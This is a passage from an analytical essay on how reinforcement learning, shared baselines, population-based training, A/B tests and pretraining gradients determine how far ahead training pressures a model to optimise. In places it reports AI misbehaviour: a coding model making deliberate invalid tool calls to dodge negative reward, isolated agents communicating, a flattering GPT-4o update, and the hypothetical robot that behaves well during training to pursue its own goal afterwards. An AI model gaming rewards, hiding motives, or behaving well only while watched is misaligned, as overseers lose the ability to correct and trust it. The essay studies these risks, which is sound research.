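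Training on users also removes the limit that the end of training would otherwise set on the incentivized episode. Carlsmith assumes that developers will keep monitoring, rewarding and updating advanced models after release, which he calls online training, and notes that such training "never needs to end". A consequence that appears in two years could then still affect an update, but it would extend the incentivized episode by two years only if the update credited it to the original action.

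Composer's training also shows how an agent can influence which examples reach the update. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model had made an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, so that it never received the negative reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the model has a 20% chance of success. A genuine attempt then gets −0.6 on average. A discarded example contributes nothing to the update, which under a plain policy gradient is equivalent to a reward of 0. Training makes genuine attempts less likely, so everything else the model might do becomes more likely, including invalid calls. Cursor solved the problem by keeping these examples and giving them negative reward.

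In this case the benefit came within the same episode, so the example isn't evidence of pressure across episodes. But what the developers keep from one episode helps determine the model that acts in the next, and the agent had gained some control over what they kept. Carlsmith mentions a related possibility, that if developers train on only some episodes, a model that cares about the reward it will actually receive might try to get its episode chosen. A model that cares about the reward it would receive if its episode were chosen has no reason to do this.

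### A link made by the baseline

So far, one episode has affected another through the world. The algorithm can also connect them if its baseline is the average reward of several attempts, or runs, at the same task. In the giving game, a similar baseline counted a gift's later benefit against the decision to give, and parallel runs can have the same problem. *CoRPO* (2025), a paper on the weaknesses of this kind of baseline, gives a version that includes the run's own reward in the average. With G runs, the update for run i uses

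Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_G)/G

where Rᵢ is the run's reward and Aᵢ, the reward minus the baseline, is called its advantage.

Suppose that an action in one run raises the reward of each other run by δ and leaves its own reward unchanged. The following is a derivation from the formula, not an experimental finding. The total reward rises by δ(G − 1), so the average rises by δ(G − 1)/G, and the helpful run's advantage falls by the same amount. With eight runs and δ = 1:

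| | Change in reward | Change in advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The run that helps | 0 | −0.875 |
| Each of the seven others | +1 | +0.125 |

The update pushes the helpful action down by 0.875, although the action did not lower the run's own reward and raised the group's total reward by 7. The other runs' gains do not make up for this. Each gets an extra 0.125 for whatever it was doing, and if their actions are independent of the helper's, that extra amount favours no action over another on average. If the baseline had been fixed instead of depending on the other runs' rewards, the update would have neither encouraged nor discouraged the helpful action.

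More generally, if an action raises the run's own reward by b and each other run's by δ, its advantage changes by

(b − δ)(G − 1)/G

Training encourages the action only if it benefits its own run more than it benefits each of the others. If the action gains its own run 0.5 points (b) and each of the other seven runs 1 point (δ), the group gains 7.5 points in total, but the action's own run gets an advantage of about −0.44, so the update discourages the action. Training can also encourage sabotage, because an action that takes a point from each of the other runs and leaves its own run's reward unchanged raises its own run's advantage by 0.875. An action that raises every run's reward equally, such as tampering with a shared grader, would get no extra encouragement or discouragement.

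In the earlier example of models that share a codebase, a copy gave up some of its own reward to help another. The shared baseline would discourage helping even when the helper lost no reward. This baseline also fits awkwardly with Carlsmith's definition, under which the episode is a period that training punishes a model for not optimising. The updates do depend on what the action causes in other runs, but they punish the model for improving outcomes in those runs.

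Many methods also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how widely they vary. *ClawGym II* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes this version. Suppose all eight runs would have scored 0, but one raises the other seven to 1 while still scoring 0 itself. The average is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the helper's advantage is about −2.65 and each of the others gets about +0.38. If the help had raised each score by only 0.1, the standard deviation would have shrunk proportionally and the advantages would have been practically the same. Even slight help can therefore lead to a large penalty when runs would otherwise tie.

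The derivation assumes that the runs belong to the same group, that the help reaches the others before the algorithm calculates their rewards, and that the algorithm gives the helper no separate credit for their success. It also assumes that the help reaches the other runs regardless of what those runs do, which could easily be false. Suppose one run leaves a useful note on a shared server, and only three of the other seven read it, gaining a point each. The writer's advantage falls by 0.375 while each reader's rises by 0.625, so training encourages reading notes and discourages writing them.

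Training could encourage both writing and reading notes if the two went together. Suppose three of the eight runs write notes and read one another's, so that each gains 2 points. Their advantage rises by 1.25 each, and that of the other five falls by 0.75. The advantage of a run that read without writing would rise by more, 1.5. But if the model hasn't learned to separate the two habits, training will reinforce both.

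Published accounts of these methods generally assume some form of independence between runs. *ClawGym II* describes the runs as independent. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026), which studies errors in this kind of baseline, also assumes that the responses are sampled independently from the model. But runs can choose their actions independently and still change one another's rewards through a shared server. *GR2PO* (2026), which applies the method to robot control, states the stronger condition that the parallel environments change independently of one another.

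Developers try to meet this condition by giving each run its own isolated computer, but isolation can fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate communicated with one another during an evaluation. An evaluation does not update the model, so this case demonstrates a link between runs but no training pressure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes rare cases during training, and says the most serious kind became more common over one training run. That rise might mean that training rewarded such communication, but it doesn't show which effects on other runs the updates credited. OpenAI also believes the behaviour began as a generalisation from training agents to work in teams.

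Failures of isolation can also undermine context swapping, a remedy that Krueger and colleagues propose. It moves several learners among copies of an environment, so that a learner that makes a sacrifice in one copy has left before the benefit arrives. Their paper states that the method depends on the copies not influencing one another. If all the copies drew on the same users, a learner could still encounter the results of its earlier actions after moving.

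### No pressure, and pressure against

A link between episodes can exist without training pressuring a model to use it. The programmer's patience carries over from one of Tab's suggestions to the next, but under the simplified reward no suggestion gets credit for preserving it. With the shared baseline, a link can even create pressure in the opposite direction. Drawing a conclusion about the incentivized episode from a link requires tracing the later reward back to the action that the update credits with it.

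A complete reset also doesn't mean that training teaches a model not to care about later episodes. Demski argues in *IID vs Myopia* that when episodes are independent, a model doesn't need to learn strategies that span them, but a model that already cares about later episodes doesn't need to unlearn this either.

In the game of giving and taking, suppose a model weights the next day's reward at w times the current day's, and has accurate information about whether gifts will arrive. If a complete reset deletes every gift, the model takes every day, whatever w is. A model with w = 1 earns exactly as much as one with w = 0, so the updates don't favor either. w then depends on how training started and on side effects of learning other things.

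Now suppose that gifts do arrive, and that a plain policy gradient credits each action only with the same day's reward. The model gives if 10w is greater than 1, which means w is above 0.1. Giving earns one point less than taking that day, so training pushes against values of w above 0.1. It has no effect on values below 0.1, because models with those values already take. If a gift were worth 1,000 points, the threshold would fall to 0.001. So the incomplete reset, combined with an algorithm that ignores the next day, trains indifference to later episodes more than the complete reset does, but only for sacrifices that the model has a chance to make.

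Even this pressure might not affect a model that understood its situation. Resets do not undo updates to the model's parameters, and a model could take these updates into account. Carlsmith repeats a hypothetical example from Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in which developers train a robot to go to location A, but the robot wants to reach location B as often as possible. The robot goes through two training episodes, each followed by an update, and then three episodes without updates. If it goes to B in the first episode, the update makes it go to A from then on, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes and then to B, it reaches B three times. This plan would work even if the developers perfectly reset the robot's surroundings after every episode. Training did not reward the plan for its later results, since each update credited the robot only with going to A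 in that episode.

Developers may not always want to train an agent to avoid affecting what comes later. Krueger and colleagues point out that having no incentive to change people's preferences differs from having an incentive to preserve them, and that the first is often better. A news recommender trained to keep its readers' interests fixed would have a reason to withhold an article containing a good argument. If training neither rewarded nor penalised changes in those interests, readers could still change their minds because of what they read.

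## Selection among whole models

Developers often train several models, or save several versions of one model, then compare the results and keep the best. This slower process is an outer loop, and the ordinary updates inside it are the inner loop. The outer loop keeps or discards whole models without working out which action earned which reward, so it can favour a sacrifice that the inner loop penalises.

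Carlsmith gives an admittedly unrealistic example in which 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, a strategy video game. A learning algorithm updates the agents as they play, and the developers keep only the agent that performs best in the last game. Suppose the algorithm credits each action only with reward from the same game, and an agent can give up reward in an early game to do better in the last one. The updates would discourage this sacrifice, but the developers would be more likely to keep an agent that made it anyway.

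In this example, the first 99 games influence the outer loop's selection only through their effect on the hundredth. The outer loop would select an agent that lost all 99 but played the best final game over one that won all 99.

### Population-based training

The outer loop in most of the experiments by Krueger and colleagues is population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced as a way of tuning a model's settings while it trains. A common version works as follows:

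1. Start a group of models, each with its own parameters and its own settings, such as the learning rate.
2. Train each model by gradient descent for a number of steps, T, known as the interval.
3. Measure how well each model performs.
4. Replace the worst 20% with copies of models from the best 20%, including their settings.
5. Change the settings slightly at random, for example by multiplying them by 0.8 or 1.2, and return to step 2.

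In their reinforcement learning experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues trained groups of 10 to 80 agents and compared them every 1 to 10 million steps by their rewards in the last ten episodes. On a set of three-dimensional tasks, the method raised average performance from 93% to 106% of the human level. The comparison can also use a measure other than the one gradient descent optimises. For translation models, Jaderberg and colleagues used BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches human ones and which gradient descent usually can't optimise directly.

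An outer loop can also change the period that the inner loop covers. One setting in these experiments was the number of steps an agent took before each update. On a maze level where the agent had to remember a goal's location, selection gradually increased this number. Each update then drew on a longer stretch of the agent's experience, although nobody had decided to lengthen it.

However, the outer loop can also favour short-term gains, because a model's later performance counts only if it survives each earlier comparison. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes the method as greedy and notes that this can lower performance later in training. Good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of the run, but lowering it tends to bring quicker gains, so frequent comparisons can favour lowering it too soon.

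### Results on two simple tests

Krueger and colleagues added population-based training to the plain learners that had passed their two tests, the cooperation game and the prediction of two random numbers. In each test, a learner can accept a worse result now to get a better one in the next round. The inner loop stayed myopic in both tests, and the outer loop compared learners only on the last round of each interval.

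In the prediction test, predicting just above 0.5 for one number, which averages zero, adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in that round. It also removes the other number's entire variance from the next round's error. Gradient descent on the current round's error takes only the increase into account. But a learner that always makes this prediction reaches the last round with the other number already fixed, so it does better in the comparison if that variance is more than 0.25.

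With population-based training, learners often failed both tests, and did so more often in larger groups and with shorter intervals. In the cooperation game, Krueger and colleagues tried groups of 10, 100 and 1,000, and found that the outer loop produced cooperation only when the group was large enough and the interval short enough. They explain that larger groups are more likely to include an unusually cooperative agent, which selection can copy, and that shorter intervals give selection more opportunities.

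Larger groups are much more likely to start with a highly cooperative agent. Each agent's initial log-odds of defecting come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about 1.4% of agents start out cooperating more than 90% of the time. A group of 10 has a 13% chance of including at least one such agent, a group of 100 has a 76% chance, and a group of 1,000 will include about 14 on average.

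To see how selection spreads cooperation, suppose that 50 of 100 agents cooperate on 90% of days and the other 50 on 10%, each choosing independently from day to day. The table shows the average number of agents of each kind that would get each reward in a comparison.

| Yesterday, then today | Reward | Mostly cooperative agents | Mostly defecting agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, defected | +1/2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
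| Cooperated, cooperated | 0 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| Defected, defected | −1/2 | 0.5 | 40.5 |
| Defected, cooperated | −1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

About 15 of the best 20 agents mostly cooperate, and about 15 of the worst 20 mostly defect. Replacing the worst 20 with copies of the best 20 therefore raises the number of agents that mostly cooperate from 50 to about 61 in one step.

The inner loop pushes the other way, but often much more slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1, in the middle of the range Krueger and colleagues used, ten days of REINFORCE would on average lower an agent's probability of cooperating from 90% to about 89.6%. Selection also copies learning rates, and among cooperative agents it should favour low ones, because those with low rates drift towards defection more slowly.

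Krueger and colleagues then tested whether a longer period was enough to produce cooperation without population-based training. They used REINFORCE as the outer loop as well, this time to maximise the total reward over the last T days. Agents cooperated only when T was greater than 1. This fits the payoffs. Cooperating costs half a point on each of the T days, and adds a point on the following day for all but the last of them. If the starting state is fixed, the total reward changes with the probability of cooperating at a rate of

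(T − 1) − T/2 = T/2 − 1

This is −1/2 for one day, 0 for two days and +4 for ten. On this calculation, the outer loop would be neutral at two days and favour cooperation from three days onwards.

### Cooperation with one-day intervals

Population-based training led to cooperation even when T was 1. Each comparison then covers a single day, on which defecting always earns more. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection was picking up a correlation, since an agent that cooperates today probably cooperated yesterday as well and so tends to get a higher reward. The averages in Q-learning can favour cooperation for a similar reason.

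They illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate until one of them switches to defecting. There is no inner loop, and each day the best agent replaces the worst. They follow the example for two days and write that "the cycle repeats". Working through the payoffs gives a different result:

| Day | Rewards of defectors | Rewards of cooperators | What selection does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1/2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Replaces a cooperator with a defector |
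| 2 | +1/2, −1/2 | 0, 0, 0 | Replaces one defector with the other |
| 3 | −1/2, −1/2 | 0, 0, 0 | Replaces a defector with a cooperator |
| 4 | −1/2 | −1, 0, 0, 0 | Replaces one cooperator with another |
| 5 | −1/2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Replaces the last defector with a cooperator |

The cycle breaks down on day 3, when both defectors have already used up the benefit of earlier cooperation, and defection then dies out. The example therefore supports the claim that selection can preserve cooperation, and even makes the effect look stronger than Krueger and colleagues suggest, but the example doesn't work the way they describe.

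It also doesn't explain how cooperation could spread from a single agent. If all five agents defected and one switched to cooperating, it would get −1 on its first day while the others got −1/2, and selection would replace it immediately. Cooperation had a better chance of spreading in the experiments because the agents acted randomly and started with a mixture of policies.

Krueger and colleagues treat the correlation as a separate mechanism from optimising over a longer period, but the two are hard to distinguish here. At each comparison, 80% of agents keep their parameters. If one of them cooperated on Monday, it starts Tuesday with an extra point, which improves its chances in Tuesday's comparison. The outer loop therefore credits Tuesday's reward to the same parameters that produced Monday's cooperation. A one-day interval limits what each comparison measures, but consequences still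 count in later comparisons. REINFORCE avoids this at T = 1 because it credits the day's action rather than the whole policy.

### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also tested a less abstract case, a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user visits, and a small neural network predicts which article the user will click and puts one article at the top of the page. The choice has two lasting effects. Users of that type become more or less likely to visit, depending on how much the top article interests them, and their interest in that type of article grows.

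The network learned only from the click that followed each recommendation, so its updates did not reward changing the audience. Every 10 steps, the outer loop compared 20 recommenders on accuracy and replaced the worst with copies of the best, without changing any settings. Each recommender had its own set of users, and all the sets started out identical. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with the outer loop and 20 without it, using the same random seeds for both.

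The outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and made the interests change more overall. Within a few hundred steps, the audience usually narrowed to a single type of user.

Some of this could be a side effect of better recommendations, because a recommender that shows people what they like will strengthen their interests and their loyalty. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared the amount of change at equal accuracy. The outer loop was associated with more change above about 60% accuracy and with less change at low accuracy. They take this as a sign that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive.

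The simulation was built so that recommendations would change users, and it gives little evidence of how large such effects would be on a real site. The results held across the settings tested as long as the initial audience was roughly even and users' loyalty changed faster than their interests. The experiment adds to the simpler tests by showing that an outer loop can increase a side effect of training even when the designers score only accuracy.

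### How developers choose between models

Developers also select models in less formal ways. They save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training and release the one with the best test results. They try several learning rates or reward formulas and keep the one that works best. They also run A/B tests, in which different groups of users get different versions.

An outer loop favours a sacrifice only if the benefit affects what the loop measures. If developers choose a checkpoint by its score on a fixed set of maths problems, nothing a model does to the world during training can make those problems easier. An A/B test can reward such influence, because a model's answers affect how people behave later. In the earlier example of a code editor, showing a weak suggestion gained 0.05 points immediately but lost a full point later by annoying the programmer. A week-long test could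 favour a version that withheld such suggestions, even though the training updates would not.

This depends on how the company divides up the test. If each programmer uses one version all week, a version that annoys people lowers its own acceptance rate. If the company instead picks a version at random for each suggestion, the same annoyed programmers judge both versions, so the comparison largely misses the effect of the annoyance.

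In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had checked the update with automated evaluations, safety tests and hands-on use by experts, then run an A/B test with a small number of users. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses shown side by side, and patterns of use. OpenAI does not say how long the test ran.

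Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an article for *The New York Times*, report that engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. A team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH "felt off", but OpenAI released it anyway.

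Daily return measures what users do after a conversation ends. If a flattering answer on Monday made someone more likely to open ChatGPT on Tuesday, that counted in favour of the version that gave it, even if no training update used the return visit to reinforce the answer. The selection covered a period of at least a day, whether or not the designers called each conversation an episode.

The case is weaker evidence that selection created the flattery. OpenAI attributes it mainly to changes in training, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal. The A/B test favoured a version that already had the trait. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, watched early use and feedback for two days, and started returning to the previous version on Monday.

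OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. If OpenAI does this by measuring how users feel weeks later and crediting the result to earlier answers, it will lengthen the period that training pressures the model to optimise. That may well reduce flattery, but it would also reward other ways of influencing users over several weeks.

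Selection also happens when developers test a model for bad behaviour and decide whether to release it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a 2025 essay, argues that this can conflict with the incentives in training. If developers credibly offer high reward for doing something harmful, a model that cares only about reward on the current episode will accept, and the developers will probably retrain it or decide not to release it. A model that wants influence after release has a reason to refuse, because losing the reward makes it more likely to be used later.

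The updates may penalise that refusal, while the release decision favours it. Ideally, such tests select models that refuse because they have the motives the developers intended. But *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* warns that they may also select models that are good at hiding other motives, if the developers can't tell the two apart. Developers who keep adjusting training until a model passes may also teach it to behave well in evaluations, or to recognise them. According to the essay, this seems to have happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

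### How strong outer loops are

Selection can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Keeping the best of 1,000 agents supplies at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Choosing between five candidates in an A/B test supplies at most 2.3 bits. The actual amount can be lower because luck also affects the results. The winner of a single StarCraft game, for example, may not be the best player.

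Ten bits is enough to pick out a trait that one agent in a hundred already has. But if a strategy requires a combination of abilities that only one agent in a million would have by chance, a group of 1,000 has only a 0.1% chance of including it. Gradient descent can build such a strategy gradually, without a complete version appearing first, because it adjusts all of a model's parameters a little after each batch of experience, often over many thousands of updates.

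*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on systems with a slow outer process and a fast inner one, makes a similar point about companies. If a company learned only whether it had gone bankrupt, it would get one bit of feedback on billions of decisions. Learning this way would be extremely slow and expensive, but the essay argues that it would still be useful, because bankruptcy is a real outcome, while the faster methods that guide daily decisions may optimize for the wrong thing.

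Carlsmith thinks outer loops may be much weaker than gradient descent, depending on the details. He counts "grad student descent" as one such loop, a joking name for researchers trying different learning algorithms and keeping those that work best. He also mentions the tendency of models that spread well to become more common over time. He thinks such pressures are generally weak enough to ignore when estimating how likely training is to produce models that scheme for power.

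This seems reasonable for a single choice between a few finished models, but less so when selection is frequent. In one step of population-based training, the best fifth of the group doubles its share by replacing the worst fifth, and the middle three-fifths stays the same. This supplies at most 0.4 bits, so a hundred steps could supply up to 40 if training keeps creating new differences between the models. In the tests by Krueger and colleagues, the outer loop often overcame an inner loop that pushed in the opposite direction. However, the behaviour they tested was very simple, and some agents cooperated often from the start.

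A weak outer loop can also have more effect when the inner loop doesn't counteract it. If two habits earn the same reward within an episode, the updates don't favour either, so even slight selection for one of them can build up over many comparisons.

The number of bits can also understate the effect of choosing a setting. Trying eight discount factors and keeping the best supplies at most 3 bits, but that choice determines how far ahead gradient descent counts reward in every later update. In the OpenAI Five experiments, longer horizons raised the win rate, so developers who chose the discount factor by win rate alone would have lengthened the period.

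## Tokens, turns and conversations in language-model training

Someone who trains a language model could reasonably call several different units an episode, such as the next token, a reply, everything in one context window (the text a model can read at once) or a whole conversation. Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict each token of existing text from the tokens before it. Carlsmith uses the next token as an example of a badly chosen intuitive episode, because pretraining also pressures the model to use some of its computation to help predict later tokens.

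### How later tokens train earlier computation

Most current language models are transformers. At each position in a text, a transformer calculates a series of vectors called hidden states, one layer after another, and turns the last of them into probabilities for the next token. A mechanism called attention lets the calculation at each position also use hidden states from earlier positions. The loss at a position is low if the model gave a high probability to the token that came next.

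Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the sum of the losses over the whole text. Suppose the text is "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". The hidden states at "Tower" help the model predict "is", but the model can read them again two positions later to predict "Paris". An adjustment that makes them more useful for predicting "Paris" lowers the total loss, so gradient descent favours it even if it does nothing for "is". According to *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an online essay, models start retrieving facts about the tower, such as its location, as soon as they read its name.

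Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the gradient as a sum with one term for each pair of positions:

∇L = Σ ∇ᵢLⱼ, over all i ≤ j

Here ∇ᵢLⱼ is the gradient of the loss at position j with respect to the parameters as the model used them at position i. The terms with i = j train each position to predict its own next token, and those with i < j train earlier positions to help later ones. A text of 64 tokens has 64 terms with i = j and 2,016 with i < j, though these counts don't measure how large the terms are.

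How far ahead this pressure reaches depends on how developers arrange the text. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) trained models on 4,096-token sequences that could contain several documents, and blocked attention between documents. Training could therefore adjust the computation at each position to help predict later tokens in the same document, but not tokens in the next one. Without that block, the gradient could have crossed between unrelated documents.

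### Training with the later gradients removed

A hidden state can be useful later for two reasons. The model may have computed information that is useful only for later tokens, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching. Or the information that helps predict the next token may also happen to help with later ones, which they call breadcrumbs. To find out how much pre-caching matters, they trained models without the terms for i < j. These myopic models can still read earlier hidden states, but training does not adjust those states to make them more useful later. The myopia gap is how much higher a myopic model's loss is than an ordinary model's.

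The first experiment used a toy task that rewards preparation. At each position, the model receives a random number x and a switch. The correct answer is x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if it is on. An efficient model would calculate each sine when the number arrives and add up the results when the switch is on. A model that had not prepared would have to calculate all ten sines at once.

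When the switch was on 30% of the time, ordinary two-layer models reached a loss of 0.003, compared with 1.03 for myopic ones. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26. Ordinary models still prepared when the switch was on only 1% of the time, reaching a loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic ones. At that rate, there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten switches is on, so the model usually calculates a sine it never needs.

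The gap was much smaller for natural language. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Cannot read earlier positions | 5.33 |

The gap of 0.12 means the myopic model typically gave the correct token about 11% less probability. But even without pre-caching, reading earlier positions lowered the loss by 1.93, or 94% of the improvement the ordinary model achieved. The myopic model did better than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where there is little earlier computation to use, and fell behind later.

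Preparing for later tokens only slightly worsened the ordinary model's next-token predictions. Another model, trained only to predict the next token and given the ordinary model's hidden states for the past, had a loss of 3.26, which was 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. Wu and colleagues concluded that small language models mostly rely on breadcrumbs, meaning features that are computed to predict the next token and also happen to help with later ones.

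They then continued training Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with and without the later gradients. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap grew with size. These models had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so part of the gap may reflect the difficulty of unlearning a reliance on pre-caching. But *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes the same trend, without giving figures, in informal experiments with models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. None of this measures preparation over long distances, because the texts in Wu and colleagues' experiments were only a few dozen words long.

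Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, whose loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without it. The two gaps are not directly comparable, because Wu and colleagues still let later losses train the parameters that convert earlier hidden states into the form attention uses, and Rofin and colleagues did not. This may explain part of the difference.

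Rofin and colleagues also found a third way for a model to acquire information it does not need yet. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a calculation learned because it helps immediately at one position will also run at others, where it may help only later. They tested this with a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The model kept track of squares that had no bearing on the next move, and they estimated that shared parameters contributed more to this than pre-caching did. A hidden state may therefore contain information about the future even if training never credited it for helping with later tokens.

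In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 language model, they found that the features most useful for predicting up to five tokens ahead tended to be those that mainly affected the prediction of the next token. They consider this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis. However, the finding describes the finished model, so it cannot show which gradients produced those features during training.

Monea and colleagues tested whether predicting the next token and preparing for later ones compete. They inserted an extra token after each ordinary one and made the next-token prediction at the extra token. Later positions could attend to the extra tokens only over a short distance, but could always attend to the ordinary ones. Compared with standard transformers, this lowered the loss by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion. Part of the gain came from the additional computation,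 since a variant with the same amount of computation that didn't separate the two jobs also improved on the standard model. The separated model's loss was about 0.02 lower than that variant's at every size. The two jobs seem to compete, but this raises the loss only modestly in models of these sizes.

### Preparing for later text without steering it

Pressure to prepare for later tokens is different from pressure to make them easier to predict. In pretraining, the text already exists, and the model predicts each token from the real tokens before it, whatever probabilities it gave them. Its predictions therefore have no effect on the text it has to predict later.

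Suppose half of all texts begin with A and the other half with B. The same token always follows A, while any of eight equally likely tokens can follow B. The table compares the losses, in bits, of an accurate model and a model that favours A because the text after A is easier to predict.

| | Gives A 50% | Gives A 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the first token | 1 | 1.74 |
| Average loss on the second token | 1.5 | 1.5 |
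| Average uncertainty about the second token when the model writes the text itself | 1.5 | 0.3 |

Favouring A would make the model's own writing much more predictable. But in training it raises the loss on the first token without lowering it on the second, so the updates push the probability of A back towards 50%.

A commenter on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes a model that has to predict a Fibonacci number and then the next one, which is the sum of the previous two. The model might write 55.0000000000034 instead of 55, storing the previous number, 34, in the decimals to make the next prediction easier. Training would not reward this trick, because the model makes its second prediction from the real text, which contains only 55.

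The length of the incentivized episode in pretraining therefore depends on whether we count the prediction or the internal calculation as the model's action. The prediction affects the updates only up to the end of that token, while the internal calculation affects them up to the end of the document or training sequence. Carlsmith's definition doesn't distinguish between the two, and his warning about next-token prediction applies only to the internal calculation.

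The separation is less clean when developers train models on text written by other models or by earlier versions of the same model. If the model that favours A wrote the next training set, 90% of its texts would begin with A, and the next model could predict them more easily. An ordinary update would still treat that training set as fixed, as in the research on performative prediction, and would not reward the earlier model for making the texts easier to predict. But developers who selected models by how well they predicted their own output could favour the bias towards A. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* leaves open what training on such text does in practice.

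### What planning in trained models can reveal

Researchers have also looked for planning inside trained models. Much of this work follows a finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to choose a rhyming word before writing the second line of a couplet. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They altered the hidden states at the end of the first line to suggest a different rhyme. After a line about a bird's wing, one model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the hidden states altered, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

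Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words led up to the rhyme by removing the first line and the last word of the second, then having each model fill in the missing word. Every model chose the intended rhyme more often than chance. The signs of planning were stronger in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found less planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" if it is going to say "accountant". Only the largest reliably chose "an", and suppressing its internal representation of the planned word made "an" less likely. Changing the planned rhyme in a couplet often changed the larger models' last word, but the new line led up to the new rhyme no better than the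 original line did. Comparing the new line with the original is a stricter test than comparing it with chance, which may explain why the two studies differ on how much planning there is.

Both studies found that planning increases with model size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also found this in Gemma 3. Simple classifiers predicted the coming rhyme more accurately from the hidden state at the line break than from the one at the next position, and this advantage rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. The task also matters, since *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models planned further ahead on some artificial tasks than on others.

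These results don't show how far ahead training gives credit. Thinking of "accountant" helps a model predict "an", the next token, so myopic training could teach it to do this. Myopic training could also teach a model to think of many rhymes in advance. Human poets choose words that lead up to a rhyme, so a model that has guessed the rhyme can better predict the next word.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining may even reduce the pressure to plan. If a model predicts "a" where the training text has "an", it is still given "an" before it predicts the next word, so it never has to continue from its mistake. They expect more pressure to plan in reinforcement learning, where the model has to continue from its own words, but they did not test this. Maar and colleagues found stronger planning in instruction-trained models, which is consistent with the idea, though instruction training also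 changes many other things.

### One reply or the whole task

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text it is trained on. If a reply gets a single score at the end, a simple policy gradient credits every token in the reply with that score. An early token can then become more likely because of what it led the model to write later, which doesn't happen in pretraining.

Whether training pressure carries over from one reply to the next depends on how the algorithm distributes reward. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a restaurant table for Friday without saying how many people are coming. The model can ask, or it can guess two people and propose a restaurant. Raters give the question 0.4 and the proposal 0.6, because the proposal looks more helpful. If the model asked, the user answers that there will be six people, and the model's second reply gets 0.9. If it guessed, the user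 has to correct it, the restaurant turns out to be too small, and the second reply gets 0.5.

| What the first reply gets credit for | Ask | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Its own score | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Both scores | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| The final score only | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The conversation and the raters' scores are the same under every rule. When each reply is rewarded separately, training favours guessing, and the period it pressures the model to optimise ends with the reply. Under either of the other rules, training favours asking, and the period covers the rest of the task. If the algorithm multiplies the second score by a discount d, asking returns 0.4 + 0.9d and guessing returns 0.6 + 0.5d, so asking is better when d is above 0.5.

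The way developers prepare the data sometimes determines how long the incentivized episode is. They may store the conversation up to the user's latest message as a fixed prompt, have the model write only the next reply, and score that. The first reply is then part of the prompt when the algorithm scores the second, so the model gets no credit for how the first affected the second, even if its training data contains millions of long conversations. But if raters score the first reply only after reading the whole conversation, its score may reflect what happened next.

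Suppose the training code processes both replies as one sequence but credits each only with its own score. Through attention, the update for the second reply still sends gradients into the hidden states at the first, as in pretraining. This trains the model to process the opening request in ways that help it write the second reply. But the update does not credit the decision to ask with the higher score that followed, so it does not directly train the model to ask. Developers could therefore truthfully say that each reward is limited to one reply, even though the gradients for internal computation extend over the conversation.

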